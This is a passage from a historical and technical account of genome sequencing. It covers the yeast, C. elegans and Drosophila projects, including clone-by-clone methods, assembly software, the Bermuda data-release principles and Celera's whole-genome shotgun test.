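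Motivation would also have been harder to sustain with human DNA. The paper attributes the network's success above all to the team spirit that developed as its members watched their genome approach completion. A yeast biologist who sequenced a 40 kb cosmid could expect to find about 20 genes, perhaps including some relevant to their own work, whereas the same amount of human DNA would contain about one by the estimates of the time.

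The yeast project showed that small laboratories could match a sequencing centre's accuracy when they were well coordinated and had a reason to care about the sequence. This result was of limited use to the human project, because the yeast genome was small enough that the laboratories did not also have to match a centre's output.

### What the complete sequence contained

The finished sequence was 12,068 kb long. Goffeau and colleagues found 6,275 open reading frames of at least 100 triplets and judged 390 of them unlikely to produce proteins, leaving 5,885 probable protein-coding genes. When the project began, geneticists had defined perhaps 1,000 genes of any kind.

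Researchers could classify about half of the new proteins by comparing them with proteins of known function from yeast and other species. Even this overstated what they knew, because a match often gave only a general description. A protein that resembles known protein kinases, for instance, probably attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, but the resemblance does not reveal which proteins or why. Oliver recalls that biologists could assign a function to only about 40% of the genes.

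Some of the unexplained genes had no recognisable relatives in any database. Dujon (1996), in *The yeast genome project*, called genes whose function could not be predicted "orphans" and thought the project's most striking result was how much remained unknown. Yeast was among the best-studied organisms, and nobody had expected so much of its genome to be unfamiliar. Biologists then had to reverse their usual practice by starting from a gene and looking for its function, and they organised new networks to do this.

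A complete sequence also let biologists check whether a gene was really absent, since a gene missing from a partial sequence might lie in the part not yet sequenced. Some biologists had concluded that yeast lacked histone H1, a protein that helps package DNA, because of an early view that yeast chromosomes were unusual, but the gene was on chromosome XVI. Several groups had searched hard for yeast's gamma tubulin, part of the cell's internal scaffolding, before the sequencers found its gene on chromosome XII.

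The other major surprise was how much of the genome was duplicated. Goffeau and colleagues found large blocks in which related genes had the same order and orientation on two different chromosomes. The longest pair covered 120 kb of chromosome IV and 170 kb of chromosome II and shared 18 pairs of related genes. Chromosome IV alone had at least ten such blocks. The copies had changed considerably since the duplication, with genes lost, gained and disabled in each.

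Goffeau and colleagues suggested that parts of the yeast genome had been duplicated. Oliver recounts that Ken Wolfe and Denis Shields then used the sequence to argue that the entire genome had been duplicated once, in an ancestor of yeast. Other researchers confirmed this by sequencing two related species whose ancestors had branched off before the duplication. Nobody could have recognised the pattern from chromosome III alone, because the matching blocks are on other chromosomes.

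Disrupting a gene often had no visible effect, and one possible explanation is that a duplicate did the same job. But Goffeau and colleagues warned that many duplicates might only look redundant. For example, chromosomes III and XIV both carry a gene for the enzyme citrate synthase, but the two enzymes work in different compartments of the cell. Other genes might matter only under conditions that laboratories do not reproduce, such as those on the rotting figs and grapes where yeast lives in the wild.

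### What made yeast easy

Yeast genes are unusually easy to find. Yeast has about one gene every 2 kb, which Goffeau and colleagues compared with one every 6 kb in the worm and one every 30 kb or more in humans. ORFs make up almost 70% of the yeast sequence. Only about 4% of yeast's protein-coding genes contain introns, stretches that interrupt a gene and that the cell removes before making the protein, so a yeast gene usually appears as one long ORF.

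Most human genes contain introns, which divide their coding sequence into pieces typically only about 150 bases, or 50 triplets, long. In random DNA, a run of 50 triplets has about a 9% chance of containing no stop, so pieces this short do not stand out from their surroundings, and the simple search that worked for yeast would miss most of them. Success in listing yeast's genes was therefore weak evidence that anyone could list human genes from the sequence alone.

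Yeast also has relatively few repeats. The sequencers found 52 complete copies of its mobile elements, which are pieces of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome, and 264 fragments of old ones. The largest repetitive region, on chromosome XII, is a block of about 140 copies of a 9 kb unit that contains genes for the cell's protein-making machinery. The sequencers did not read every copy. The copies they left out, along with a few smaller repeats, come to about 1,320 kb, roughly a tenth of the true genome and more than half of chromosome XII. Leaving them out did little harm because the copies were practically identical and lay side by side. Human repeats are scattered among the genes, so nobody could set them aside in the same way.

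The yeast sequencers had two almost gapless sets of cosmids, which came from the mapping work of the 1980s. In 1996 no comparable set existed for the human genome, which is about 250 times as long as yeast's.

Goffeau and colleagues considered obtaining a continuous set of clones the main difficulty for anyone moving to a larger genome. A laboratory could sequence a small bacterial genome by shotgun in less than six months, for under 50 cents a base. For genomes of 2 to 6 Mb, obtaining the clones was harder than reading or assembling them. Above 6 Mb, sequencers usually had to build libraries of large clones and then fill the gaps between them, some of which might be impossible to close. They warned that plans for genomes of 10 to 100 Mb "almost always underestimate the costs of these essential steps". The worm genome was at the top of that range.

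## 1990 to 1998: the worm, sequenced clone by clone

The worm groups already had a nearly continuous set of clones, which Goffeau and colleagues considered the hardest thing to get, but they needed to sequence faster. In 1990, John Sulston's group in Cambridge and Robert Waterston's at Washington University in St Louis set out to sequence 3 Mb in three years. At that rate, the whole genome would have taken a century. In 1992, a paper on three cosmids, just over 0.1 Mb, still counted as a milestone. The groups published 97 Mb of sequence in December 1998.

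Waterston (2018), in *John Sulston (1942–2018)*, recalls that Sulston always worked on whichever step was holding up the others, then moved on to the next, which let the groups double their output every year. The totals fit his account. Eight years of steady doubling that ended at 97 Mb would have produced about 2.7 Mb in the first three years, close to the pilot's target, and half the genome in the last year. Anyone who judged the project in 1993 by the amount of finished sequence, rather than by the growth in output, would have badly underestimated it.

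### The production line

The groups started in the middle of each chromosome, where cosmids covered the DNA well and geneticists had already placed many genes. This gave worm biologists the most useful regions first, but made the pilot easier than the rest of the job. On five of the six chromosomes, repeats are more common towards the ends, and *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* suggests that these repeats contributed to the groups' later difficulties there. The first 3 Mb were therefore a fair test of the machines and the organisation, but a poor guide to how hard the outer regions would be to sequence.

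The groups used the map to choose a path of cosmids that overlapped their neighbours by a quarter of their length on average. The final sequence used 2,527 cosmids. At 40 kb each, with that much overlap, they would cover about 76 Mb, or 78% of the total, which agrees with the mappers' finding that a fifth of the genome was available only in YACs. The overlaps added about a third to the work, but they also let the groups check cosmids against each other. One cosmid had lost a large piece of DNA, which the groups discovered only because the neighbouring cosmid still had it.

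To sequence a cosmid, technicians broke up its DNA mechanically, selected fragments of a suitable length, and put them into a bacterial virus called M13 or, later, into plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. They generally took about 900 reads for every 40 kb. A program then assembled the reads, typically into two to eight contigs, and finishers closed the gaps between them.

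Chance does not easily explain so many gaps. At 500 bases each, 900 reads would cover a cosmid 11 times over, and the gap formula predicts about one gap in every 50 cosmids at that coverage. Even if a third of the reads had been useless, fewer than half the cosmids should have had a gap. Many of the gaps were therefore probably in DNA that was hard to clone or sequence.

Inverted repeats were one such problem. In an inverted repeat, a sequence is followed by its own complement in reverse order, so a single strand can pair with itself to form a hairpin. M13 carries its DNA as a single strand. Coverage of inverted repeats improved greatly when the groups introduced plasmids, which are double-stranded, about halfway through the project. M13 also lost other sequences. Every M13 read from one cosmid lacked the same 400 bases. The finishers noticed only because the assembled sequence disagreed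 with the fragment lengths they got by cutting the cosmid with restriction enzymes. They recovered the missing piece in plasmids.

The finishers closed gaps mainly by using cloned fragments that spanned them. The fragments were chosen at the start to be two to four times as long as a read, so the two ends of a fragment could lie on either side of a gap, with the missing sequence between them. A finisher could read that sequence by starting the chemistry from a custom-made primer, a short piece of DNA that matches the edge of the gap. If no fragment spanned the gap, the finishers cut the cosmid with restriction enzymes and cloned a piece that did. When a hairpin still blocked the chemistry, they broke the fragment into pieces of 500 bases or fewer, so that some breaks fell inside the hairpin and it could no longer form.

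A finished cosmid also had to meet written rules. With rare exceptions, finishers had to read every region on both strands or with two different chemistries, and from at least two independent fragments. A second program reassembled the reads from scratch, and a person investigated any difference between the two results. At first, the groups checked that each clone matched the worm's own DNA by using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA in a test tube. They dropped this check because PCR failed more often than the clones were wrong.

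### Sequencing the YACs

When the groups ran out of useful cosmids, they tried fosmids, which are similar but have only one copy in each bacterial cell and may therefore be more stable. Fosmids bridged a third of the remaining gaps in the middle of the chromosomes and very few in the outer regions. Most of the other gaps required YACs.

A yeast cell that carries a YAC also has its own 12 Mb of DNA, some of which contaminated every preparation. The groups therefore put off most of the YAC work until the yeast sequence was complete, when they could recognise the yeast reads and discard them. This use of the yeast sequence did not depend on any similarity between yeast and worm. The consortium later wrote, however, that if it were starting again it would begin on the YACs earlier.

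The plan worked because bacteria accepted nearly all of this DNA in short fragments, though they had rejected it in 40 kb pieces. Otherwise, the groups would have known from the YACs where the missing DNA belonged but had no easy way to read it. The YAC sequences also corrected the map, confirming some links the mappers had inferred with probes and ruling out others. The published genome combined the cosmids with 257 YACs, 113 fosmids and 44 PCR products.

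By the project's later years, a few dozen sequencing machines were running around the clock. According to NHGRI's *International Genome Team Deciphers Genetic Instructions for a Complete Animal* (1998), the first shift in St Louis arrived at 5:30 a.m. to unload the night's run, and the last left about midnight. The project took about two million reads. The consortium thought it would almost certainly use the same approach again, but with BACs added to the map. The human project was already working this way, according to Human Genome News' *International Team Delivers C. elegans Sequence* (1999).

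### Programs for reading, joining and interpreting the sequence

The first software problem was getting the data out of the sequencing machines. The machines recorded sequence digitally but output it only on paper, and the manufacturer refused to disclose the file format. Waterston recalls that Sulston worked out the format one Sunday in 1991. The groups could then handle the data with their own programs.

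The next problem was deciding how far to trust each base. A sequencing machine produces a trace with a peak for each base, and the peaks become harder to distinguish towards the end of a read. PHRED, a program by Phil Green and his colleagues, identified the bases and gave each one a quality score. If *P* is the estimated probability that a base is wrong, its score is

*Q* = −10 log₁₀ *P*

A score of 10 means a one in ten chance of error, and a score of 40 means one in 10,000. Suppose two reads show a G at some position with a score of 10 each, and a third shows an A with a score of 40. If errors are independent, A is the better choice even though a majority vote would choose G, because both Gs will be wrong about one time in 100 and the A only one time in 10,000.

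Green's assembly program, PHRAP, used these scores to join the reads. It could use the whole length of a read, including the unreliable end, because it gave poor bases little weight. The scores also helped distinguish copies of a repeat. When two similar reads disagree at a base where both have high scores, a sequencing error is unlikely, and the reads probably come from different copies. Finishers then checked the assembly in an editing program, either CONSED or Rodger Staden's GAP. The scores let them concentrate on doubtful bases instead of inspecting everything.

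Better software still could not handle every repeat. The worm genome has two adjacent copies of a 108 kb segment that differ at only ten sites. That averages one difference every 11 kb, so fewer than one in twenty 500-base reads would include a difference, and the rest would fit either copy equally well. The consortium said its mapped clones let it separate large duplications like this one.

A gene could begin in one cosmid and end in the next, so once the sequence was assembled, biologists needed to see it as chromosomes instead of thousands of separate clones. Richard Durbin and Jean Thierry-Mieg's database, ACeDB ("A *C. elegans* Database"), merged the overlapping entries into a continuous view. It also displayed predicted genes, repeats and matches to known proteins alongside the sequence, so annotators could compare the evidence and correct the predictions.

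Green and LaDeana Hillier wrote GeneFinder, the program that made those predictions. A worm gene has five introns on average, so searching for long ORFs was not enough. GeneFinder looked for exons, the pieces of a gene that remain after the cell removes the introns. It combined several kinds of evidence, including how closely the sequence at each end resembled a typical intron boundary and whether the triplets in between were typical of coding DNA. It then compared the result with simulated DNA, and gave a score of *s* to a combination that would occur by chance once in 10^*s* bases. An exon with a score of 5 would occur by chance about once every 100 kb. About 85% of experimentally confirmed worm exons scored above 5. The program then selected the set of non-overlapping candidate genes with the highest total score.

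GeneFinder was better at finding parts of genes than whole ones. Of the predicted introns that the groups could check against RNA, the cell's working copy of a gene, 92% were exactly right. If errors were independent, the program would get every intron right in a gene with five of them only about 66% of the time. The starts and ends of genes were even harder to predict, because worms often copy neighbouring genes into a single RNA, and the program sometimes merged them. *Genomics in C. elegans* calls GeneFinder's predictions an excellent starting point, which seems fair, since annotators had to revise many of them.

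The human project would need tools for all of these jobs, and the worm project was one of several that helped develop them. The consortium wrote that the worm was "not a unique test-bed" and also credited the other genome projects.

### How complete the sequence was

In 1998 the consortium called the sequence "essentially complete" and estimated that it contained more than 99% of the genome. Two gaps remained inside chromosomes and three near their ends. Four longer segments were unfinished, and 139 others, probably under 1 kb each, had not been found in any clone. Some tandem repeats, in which copies of a sequence lie end to end, were also incomplete.

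The groups based the estimate of 99% on two tests. They checked how many known fragments of worm genes, and how many random clones from a library of the whole genome, appeared in the sequence. Both tests used DNA that bacteria had copied, so any DNA that could not be cloned was likely to be missing from the tests as well as the sequence. The gene fragments also gave little evidence of whether the sequence included the repeats between genes.

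By 2005 the groups had finished the remaining clones and corrected about 20 regions that were misassembled, ambiguous or partly deleted, as well as about 200 single bases, mostly in sequence from the early years. The 1998 standard of less than one error in 10,000 bases would have allowed up to 10,000 errors in the genome, so 200 is reassuring. But many of the corrections came from users' reports or from comparing the sequence with gene fragments, and these methods would find errors mainly in genes. Hillier and her co-authors estimated that the remaining error rate was below one in 100,000 bases, or fewer than 1,000 errors in the whole genome.

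The two internal gaps were harder to close. The original clones covered the genome about 30 times over, but neither they nor a new BAC library included the missing DNA. So the groups cut the fragments they needed directly from worm DNA, purified each one by size with two successive enzymes, and sequenced it in short clones. At least half of these short clones came from elsewhere in the genome, but one contig stood out each time.

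Two of the gaps were much smaller than the groups had estimated from how far the fragments moved through a gel. On chromosome III they had measured a gap of 250 kb but found 6 kb of sequence, and on chromosome IV they had measured 70 kb but found 20 kb. They suggested that the fragments had moved abnormally, perhaps because the DNA was too concentrated or had an unusual sequence. The measurements were probably not wrong in general, because a third fragment recovered the same way, from the end of chromosome II, measured 90 kb and yielded 82 kb. Despite the discrepancies, the sequence now ran without a break from one end of each chromosome to the other. It was declared complete at 100,291,840 base pairs, including the small separate genome of the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures.

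The reference genome remained the standard for more than a decade, until machines that read thousands of bases at a time could span repeats that were too long for the 500-base reads. Tyson, O'Neil and colleagues (2018), in *MinION-based long-read sequencing and assembly extends the Caenorhabditis elegans reference genome*, produced an assembly with about 2 Mb that the reference lacked, but it still had 42 gaps. Yoshimura, Ichikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Recompleting the Caenorhabditis elegans genome*, then found an extra 1.8 Mb in a modern descendant of the original laboratory strain, about 85% of which consisted of longer tandem repeats.

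The extra DNA might have arisen in the laboratory strain after the 1990s. To find out, Yoshimura and colleagues checked other large differences between the two assemblies against two wild strains that had separated from the laboratory worms long before. In 97 of the 116 cases they could settle, the wild strains agreed with the new assembly, so the old reference was probably wrong. The other 19 were real changes in the newer strain.

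Yoshimura and colleagues also found a likely cause for many of the missing repeats. Regions that came from YACs made up about 22% of the reference but overlapped 41% of the places where the new assembly had longer repeats. The yeast cells carrying this DNA had probably deleted some of the copies without leaving a visible gap. Yoshimura and colleagues regard the old mismatch between 250 kb and 6 kb as an early hint that sequence was missing.

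In 2025, Morishita reported a version with no gaps in *CGC1, a new reference genome for Caenorhabditis elegans*. It totals 106.4 Mb, about 6 Mb more than the 2005 reference. Even with reads of more than 100 kb, the team had to assemble 43 regions by hand, because standard programs got the longest tandem repeats wrong. One region is a 772 kb array with 107 copies of a unit containing genes for the cell's protein-making machinery. The 2005 team knew about this array and deliberately included only representative copies, so some of the 6 Mb was already known to be missing.

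The 1998 sequence contained about 91% of this total, and the 2005 version about 94%. These percentages are approximate because repeat arrays can change length over generations. *WormBase in 2022*, an account of the worm community's main database, also notes that no living stock matches the old reference exactly, because the clones used for the reference came from several populations of the same strain. The old reference was much more accurate for genes than for repeats. Of its protein-coding genes, 99.1% still encode at least one unchanged product in the new assembly, which adds between 13 and 183 genes, depending on how much evidence is required. In June 2026, O'Connor, Moya and colleagues published a similarly complete genome for a related worm in *A gap-free, telomere-to-telomere genome assembly for the Caenorhabditis briggsae reference strain AF16*.

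For most biologists looking for a gene, the 1998 sequence was therefore nearly as complete as the consortium believed. But for more than twenty years it gave too high an estimate of how much of an animal's genome clones and short reads could recover.

### Releasing the sequence before publication

The groups put raw sequence on the internet as it came off the machines, long before they published a paper. Most biologists at the time kept their data private until publication, and the European yeast laboratories had also held theirs back at first.

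Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the practice to the 1970s and 1980s, when worm laboratories exchanged unpublished results through visits, workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Sulston sent out copies of the incomplete physical map on magnetic tape. By 1995 computers and networks had improved enough for the sequencers to release new data daily.

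The two groups released their data early for largely practical reasons. They were on different continents, each needed to know what the other had finished, and journals were too slow for that. Early release also let other people check the data, and some later corrections came from users. Waterston adds that sharing the map had led the whole community to help connect it to known genes, which the two groups could not have done alone.

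In the mid-1990s Sulston and Waterston took up human sequencing and found human geneticists much less willing to cooperate. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, concern about this helped prompt a meeting in February 1996, which the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, held on neutral ground in Bermuda. The roughly 50 scientists and administrators who attended agreed that sequencing centres should release human data immediately, give no one privileged access, and not seek patents on it. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles, and their best-known requirement was daily release.

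The Human Genome Organisation's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* states that all the participants endorsed the principles but that some centres might face legal obstacles. A second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, set quality standards. According to the Wellcome Trust's *Summary of the Report of the Second International Strategy Meeting*, most human sequence was to have at most one error in 10,000 bases, and centres were to check their assemblies with at least two restriction enzymes. The worm groups already met that error rate and used several enzymes to check most of their cosmids.

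Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that the idea of releasing data daily came most directly from the worm project. Other historians emphasise the public DNA databases of the 1980s or the free software movement, and since 1992 American funders had required genome researchers to release their data within six months. Those influences help explain why sharing seemed reasonable, but not why the limit became a day instead of six months. The worm groups had shown that daily release was workable, and their leaders argued for it in Bermuda. They also had the support of the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

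The worm project tested the sequencing technology more fully than it tested the policy of making sequences public, because worm DNA had little commercial value, whereas companies and some governments hoped to patent human genes. Once a sequence was public, it was much harder for anyone to patent a gene whose function was unknown, and preventing such patents became one of the main arguments for the policy. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own existing or planned policies before their scientists could comply.

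The need for a daily deadline is also open to question. In Sun's NHGRI article *Worm genome sequencing influenced Human Genome Project's data sharing principles*, Sulston says that nobody could have completed the human sequence if researchers had refused to share their data. Maxson Jones and colleagues accept that sharing was valuable but conclude that the project rarely, if ever, needed it daily. Some centre leaders thought daily release unrealistic and never attempted it, and even Sulston's and Waterston's centres sometimes missed the deadline. The Human Genome Project extended the rules to its model organisms in 1998, the year the worm groups published their sequence.

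## 1997 to 2000: the fly and the test of whole-genome shotgun sequencing

In May 1997, while the worm groups were still sequencing from their map, the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Gene Myers proposed sequencing the human genome without a map. Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, suggested that laboratories around the world break up DNA from several people and read both ends of each fragment. One or a few computing groups would then assemble all the reads at once. Phil Green, who had written the worm groups' assembly program, replied in the same issue of the journal. Green (1997), in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*, argued that the plan would probably fail, and that it would cost more than clone-by-clone sequencing even if it worked.

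Weber and Myers relied on mate pairs, which are reads from the two ends of one fragment. At least half of the fragments would be 5 to 20 kb long, so that a pair could straddle most repeats. To test the plan, they simulated where the reads would fall. At tenfold coverage, mate pairs linked the full length of an imaginary 400 Mb chromosome in all 100 runs. They predicted that about 16,000 gaps would remain in the human genome, averaging 70 bases each.

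The simulation assumed, without assembling any sequence, that a program would correctly join any two overlapping reads unless the overlap lay inside a repeat. It also assumed that repeats made up a quarter of the genome and were no more than 1,500 bases long. Green objected that real repeats occur in clusters, and that some duplicated regions extend over hundreds of kilobases, with copies that differ at fewer than one base in 1,000. Researchers using mapped clones could often separate the copies before sequencing them. Using DNA from several people would make the copies harder to tell apart, because two slightly different reads might come from two copies of a repeat or from the same place in two people's genomes.

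Green worried most that nobody would discover a failure in time. Clone-by-clone sequencers finish their first clones early, so they learn quickly whether their data are good. Under the new plan, assembly and finishing would begin only after the laboratories had produced nearly all the reads. If the reads then proved inadequate, "the entire project would have to be junked".

The two sides also disagreed about cost. Weber and Myers put clone-by-clone sequencing at $900 million and their own plan at $390 million, including $90 million for computing but nothing for closing gaps. Green replied that mapping and preparing clones, the steps Weber and Myers hoped to avoid, accounted for less than 10% of the cost of clone-by-clone sequencing. Random reading accounted for up to 70% at about sevenfold coverage, so at tenfold coverage the reads alone could cost as much as a finished clone-by-clone sequence.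 Part of this disagreement was about the goal. Weber and Myers wanted biologists to have most of the genes soon and would leave difficult regions for later, whereas Green was pricing a sequence with less than one error in 10,000 bases.

Green doubted that a trial could settle the argument, writing that "it does not even seem possible to do a convincing pilot study". Bacteria had few repeats, so success with them proved little. A trial on one part of the human genome would not show how well the cloned fragments represented the rest. The complications from repeats also grow roughly as the square of their number, so even a large trial region would understate the difficulty of the whole genome. This last argument also applies to a trial on a smaller genome.

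### Why Celera chose the fly

Craig Venter had led the first shotgun sequencing of a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, which has 1.8 Mb of DNA. In May 1998 he was setting up a company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome in the same way, and Myers joined it to build the assembly program. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Venter approached Gerald Rubin, who led the public fly project in Berkeley, and offered to sequence the fly first, free of charge. Rubin called it "an offer that was too good to turn down".

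The public project had been progressing slowly. Rubin (1996), in *The Drosophila Genome Project*, reported just over 2 Mb of finished sequence after a two-year pilot and expected sequencing the 120 Mb of euchromatin to take another five to seven years. By the time of Venter's offer, the Berkeley group had finished about a fifth of the euchromatin.

The fly's euchromatin is 67 times as long as the *Haemophilus* genome, and the human genome is 25 times as long as the fly's euchromatin, so the jump from bacterium to fly was proportionally larger than the jump from fly to human. The fly also offered a large body of known sequence and map data for checking the results, which no human trial could have offered in 1998. Adams, Celniker and colleagues report in *The Genome Sequence of Drosophila melanogaster* that, by the end of the project, public laboratories had mapped more than 95% of the euchromatin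 with BACs and finished 29 Mb, almost a quarter of it. Mark Adams, a vice president at Celera, told HHMI that the company wanted an organism with enough existing map and sequence data to validate the strategy.

In other respects the fly was an easy test. The DNA came from an inbred strain, so there would be few differences between individuals, which were one of Green's main concerns. *Finishing a whole-genome shotgun* (Celniker, Wheeler and colleagues, 2002) later confirmed that large duplications are much rarer in flies than in mammals. The fly's most troublesome repeats were mobile elements of 7 to 9 kb, which a 10 kb fragment was just long enough to span.

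Celera Genomics and the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project announced their collaboration in January 1999. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding*, Celera would read the genome to tenfold coverage by about July and pay for this itself. Berkeley and its European collaborators would read the ends of 12,500 large clones, map the genome, sequence many BACs lightly, and then help to close the gaps. Neither side was legally required to do its share.

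Rubin's federal grant allowed his group to use other people's sequence only after it was public, so Celera agreed to deposit its contigs in GenBank, the public database, by 1 January 2000. This was much slower than the worm groups' daily releases, but it let biologists use the sequence without restriction.

The memorandum described the project as a test of both the method and whether public and private groups could work together. In NHGRI's *Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project and Celera Shake Hands* (1999), Francis Collins called it a pilot for a similar partnership on the human genome. The institute hoped to save $10 million and two years. Rubin afterwards estimated the savings at 18 months and probably $10 million, the Progress Educational Trust reported.

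### How the program assembled the fly

Celera had about 300 sequencing machines, which cost $300,000 each, and produced the reads between spring and early September 1999. Myers and colleagues designed their program to make the safest joins first, and riskier ones only when no safe ones remained.

The program started with 3.16 million reads, which averaged 551 bases after the team had trimmed their unreliable ends. Nearly three quarters of the reads were in mate pairs, with 654,000 pairs from 2 kb fragments and 497,000 pairs from 10 kb fragments. The public laboratories supplied another 12,152 pairs from the two ends of BACs, with the reads in each pair about 130 kb apart.

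Mate pairs help only if the reads are paired correctly. In the *Haemophilus* project, 10 to 20% of the pairs were wrong, because samples ran side by side through a slab of gel and a read could be assigned to a neighbouring lane. Celera's machines ran each sample through its own thin tube, and only 0.34% of the pairs were wrong. Green had warned that mislabelling could ruin a whole-genome project before anyone noticed, and the new machines removed its main cause.

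The program compared every read with a list of known fly repeats. It masked 7.5% of the sequence, mostly genes for the cell's protein-making machinery and DNA from the heterochromatin, and ignored these stretches when looking for overlaps. It flagged another 8.7%, mostly mobile elements, but still included them in the search.

The assembler then searched for reads that shared at least 40 bases with fewer than 6% mismatches. It made 32 million comparisons a second and found 212 million overlaps. A typical read end overlapped about 14 other reads, as random coverage predicts. Some ends overlapped as many as 4,000 reads, a clear sign that they lay in repeats.

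**Building uncontested blocks.** Next, the program joined reads wherever no other overlap suggested a different join. The toy genome from the first section shows where this process stops:

```
tt CATCG aa CATCG gg CATCG ac
```

A read that runs from *tt* into CATCG could continue into *aa*, *gg* or *ac*, so the block containing *tt* has to end inside the repeat. But reads from the middles of the three copies fit together perfectly and may form a single false block. In the fly, this step reduced the 3.16 million reads to 54,000 blocks of two or more reads.

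The program identified false blocks by their excess coverage. If *F* reads fall at random on a genome of length *G*, a unique block of length *r* should contain about *rF*/*G* of them. For a block with *k* reads, the program compared the probability of that count in a unique block with its probability in a block made from two merged copies. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

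*A* = *rF*/*G* − *k* ln 2

In the fly data, a new read began about every 38 bases. A unique 10 kb block would therefore contain about 263 reads and score 263 − 182 = 81. If the block came from two merged copies, it would contain about 526 reads and score 263 − 365 = −102. The program treated only blocks that scored above 10 as unique. A unique block of 1 kb would typically score about 8, so the shortest blocks needed other evidence.

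The 9,413 blocks that passed contained 115.4 Mb, nearly all of the euchromatin. The program could extend many of these blocks a short way into the neighbouring repeat, and merge some of them, by working out where repeats began. That left about 8,400 blocks, averaging 13.9 kb.

The program then used mate pairs to order the blocks and estimate the distances between them. It required at least two pairs to agree, because two mistaken pairs would almost never agree by chance. It used pairs from the 2 kb and 10 kb fragments first, then the BAC ends for longer distances. The result was 3,736 contigs, averaging 31 kb, in ordered scaffolds.

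Most of the remaining gaps contained repeats. The program filled them in three rounds, which the team named after stones of decreasing size. The table gives the results for the shotgun data alone.

| Round | Evidence for placing a block | Blocks placed | Gaps closed | Sequence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | At least two mate pairs that agreed | 2,827 | 667 | 1.70 Mb |
| Stones | One mate pair, plus a chain of overlaps across the gap | 160 | 77 | 0.14 Mb |
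| Pebbles | The best available chain of overlaps | 30,998 | 1,257 | 3.21 Mb |

The pebbles closed more gaps than the other two rounds combined, but the evidence for their placement was the weakest. Myers and colleagues knew that some were in the wrong copy of a repeat, especially inside long mobile elements. They accepted these errors in exchange for contigs that now averaged 50 kb.

### Why so many gaps remained

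The gap formula from the first section, *N*·e^(−*c*(1−*t*)), gives the number of gaps expected by chance alone. The 3.16 million reads covered the euchromatin 14.6 times, and the required overlap of 40 bases was 7.3% of an average read, so the exponent is −13.5 and the formula predicts about four gaps.

The assembly that Celera and Berkeley published had 1,630 gaps, and it also used extra data. The team produced a shotgun-only assembly from Celera's reads and the BAC ends, and a joint assembly that added sequence from the public laboratories' clones. They also ran the assembly program on a random sample of the shotgun reads with only 6.5-fold coverage. The table compares the formula's predictions with the gaps inside scaffolds longer than 100 kb, which contained more than 95% of the assembled sequence.

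| Data | Coverage | Gaps predicted | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the shotgun reads | 6.5 | 3,400 | 7,111 |
| All the shotgun reads | 14.6 | 4 | 1,887 |
| Joint data | 16.6 | fewer than 1 | 1,434 |

At 6.5-fold coverage, chance explains about half of the gaps, and possibly more, because some of the reads came from heterochromatin and did not cover the euchromatin. Additional reads closed most of those gaps. At 14.6-fold coverage, chance explains almost none of the 1,887 remaining gaps, and reading more of the same fragments would have closed few of them.

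One reason is that the reads were not evenly spread. The DNA came from embryos of both sexes, and males have only one X chromosome, so the X was present at three quarters of the level of most other chromosomes. Celniker and colleagues put the coverage at about ninefold on the X and twelvefold elsewhere. At those levels, the formula predicts about 85 gaps on the X and 30 on the rest. The total of about 115 is far more than four, but it still leaves more than 1,500 gaps unexplained.

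Myers and colleagues examined the edges of the 1,434 gaps in the joint assembly to find their causes. At 927 of them, no read extended into the gap from either side, so the sequence was probably missing from the data. Another 244 had known repeats on both sides, which suggests that the program had the reads but could not place them. The causes of the other 263 were less clear.

When finishers later read the missing sequence, they found that repeats mattered more than this count had indicated. Celniker and colleagues classified 1,531 gaps in a slightly improved version of the assembly. About 38% contained simple repeats, in which a motif of a few bases recurs many times, 31% contained mobile elements, and only 19% contained unique sequence. The two counts are probably compatible, because simple repeats are often hard to clone or read, and a gap caused by one would look like missing data rather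 than a failure of assembly. The X chromosome had less than a fifth of the sequence but nearly half of all the gaps and 60% of the gaps in unique sequence, as expected from its thinner coverage.

The 6.5-fold trial was more encouraging about large-scale structure. It had nearly four times as many gaps as the full shotgun data, but its 43 scaffolds contained more than 95% of the sequence in the 25 largest scaffolds of the joint assembly. Mate pairs still kept the contigs in order, so biologists could get a usable draft from less than half of the reads, though finishing it would take far more work.

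### Checking the result

The credit due to the shotgun method depends on which assembly is considered. The public clone sequence closed several hundred gaps but added only 0.16 Mb to the large scaffolds, which otherwise barely changed. The assembly program did not use the fact that reads from the same clone must lie near each other. However, even the shotgun-only assembly depended on BAC ends from public laboratories. Those laboratories also provided the map, which let the team place another 84 small scaffolds on the chromosomes, mostly near the centromeres, where repeats are dense.

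To check the order of the shotgun-only assembly, Myers and colleagues compared it with independent maps of short marker sequences. Of 2,117 pairs of markers, 17 were in a different order. A separate map of clones supported the assembly for nine of these, and the other eight were unresolved at publication. The clone map differed from the assembly in 11 places. The team traced one of these to a clone made of two unrelated pieces of DNA, and the other ten to misplaced clones in the map.

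The results were impressive for a method that many sequencers had expected to fail, but the test was coarse. The markers were about 50 kb apart on average, and extra or missing DNA between two markers would not change their order.

For a finer check, the team compared the shotgun assembly with the older, finished sequence of a 2.9 Mb region around *Adh*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. This region was then the longest continuous stretch of finished fly DNA. Outside repeats, the two sequences differed at 140 bases, or about one in 20,000. At 78 of these positions, many of Celera's reads agreed with one another, so the error was probably in the older sequence. Inside repeats, the sequences differed at about one base in 260.

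The *Adh* comparison also revealed 15 larger differences, ranging from 33 bases to 9 kb. Three were probably real differences between the flies that the two groups had sequenced. Four involved the number of copies in a tandem repeat, and in three of these the program had left out a copy. The remaining eight were inside mobile elements, where the program had probably chosen the wrong pebbles. One of these eight replaced 3,500 bases. All 15 differences were in the roughly 2.5% of the assembly that the program had built entirely from pebbles.

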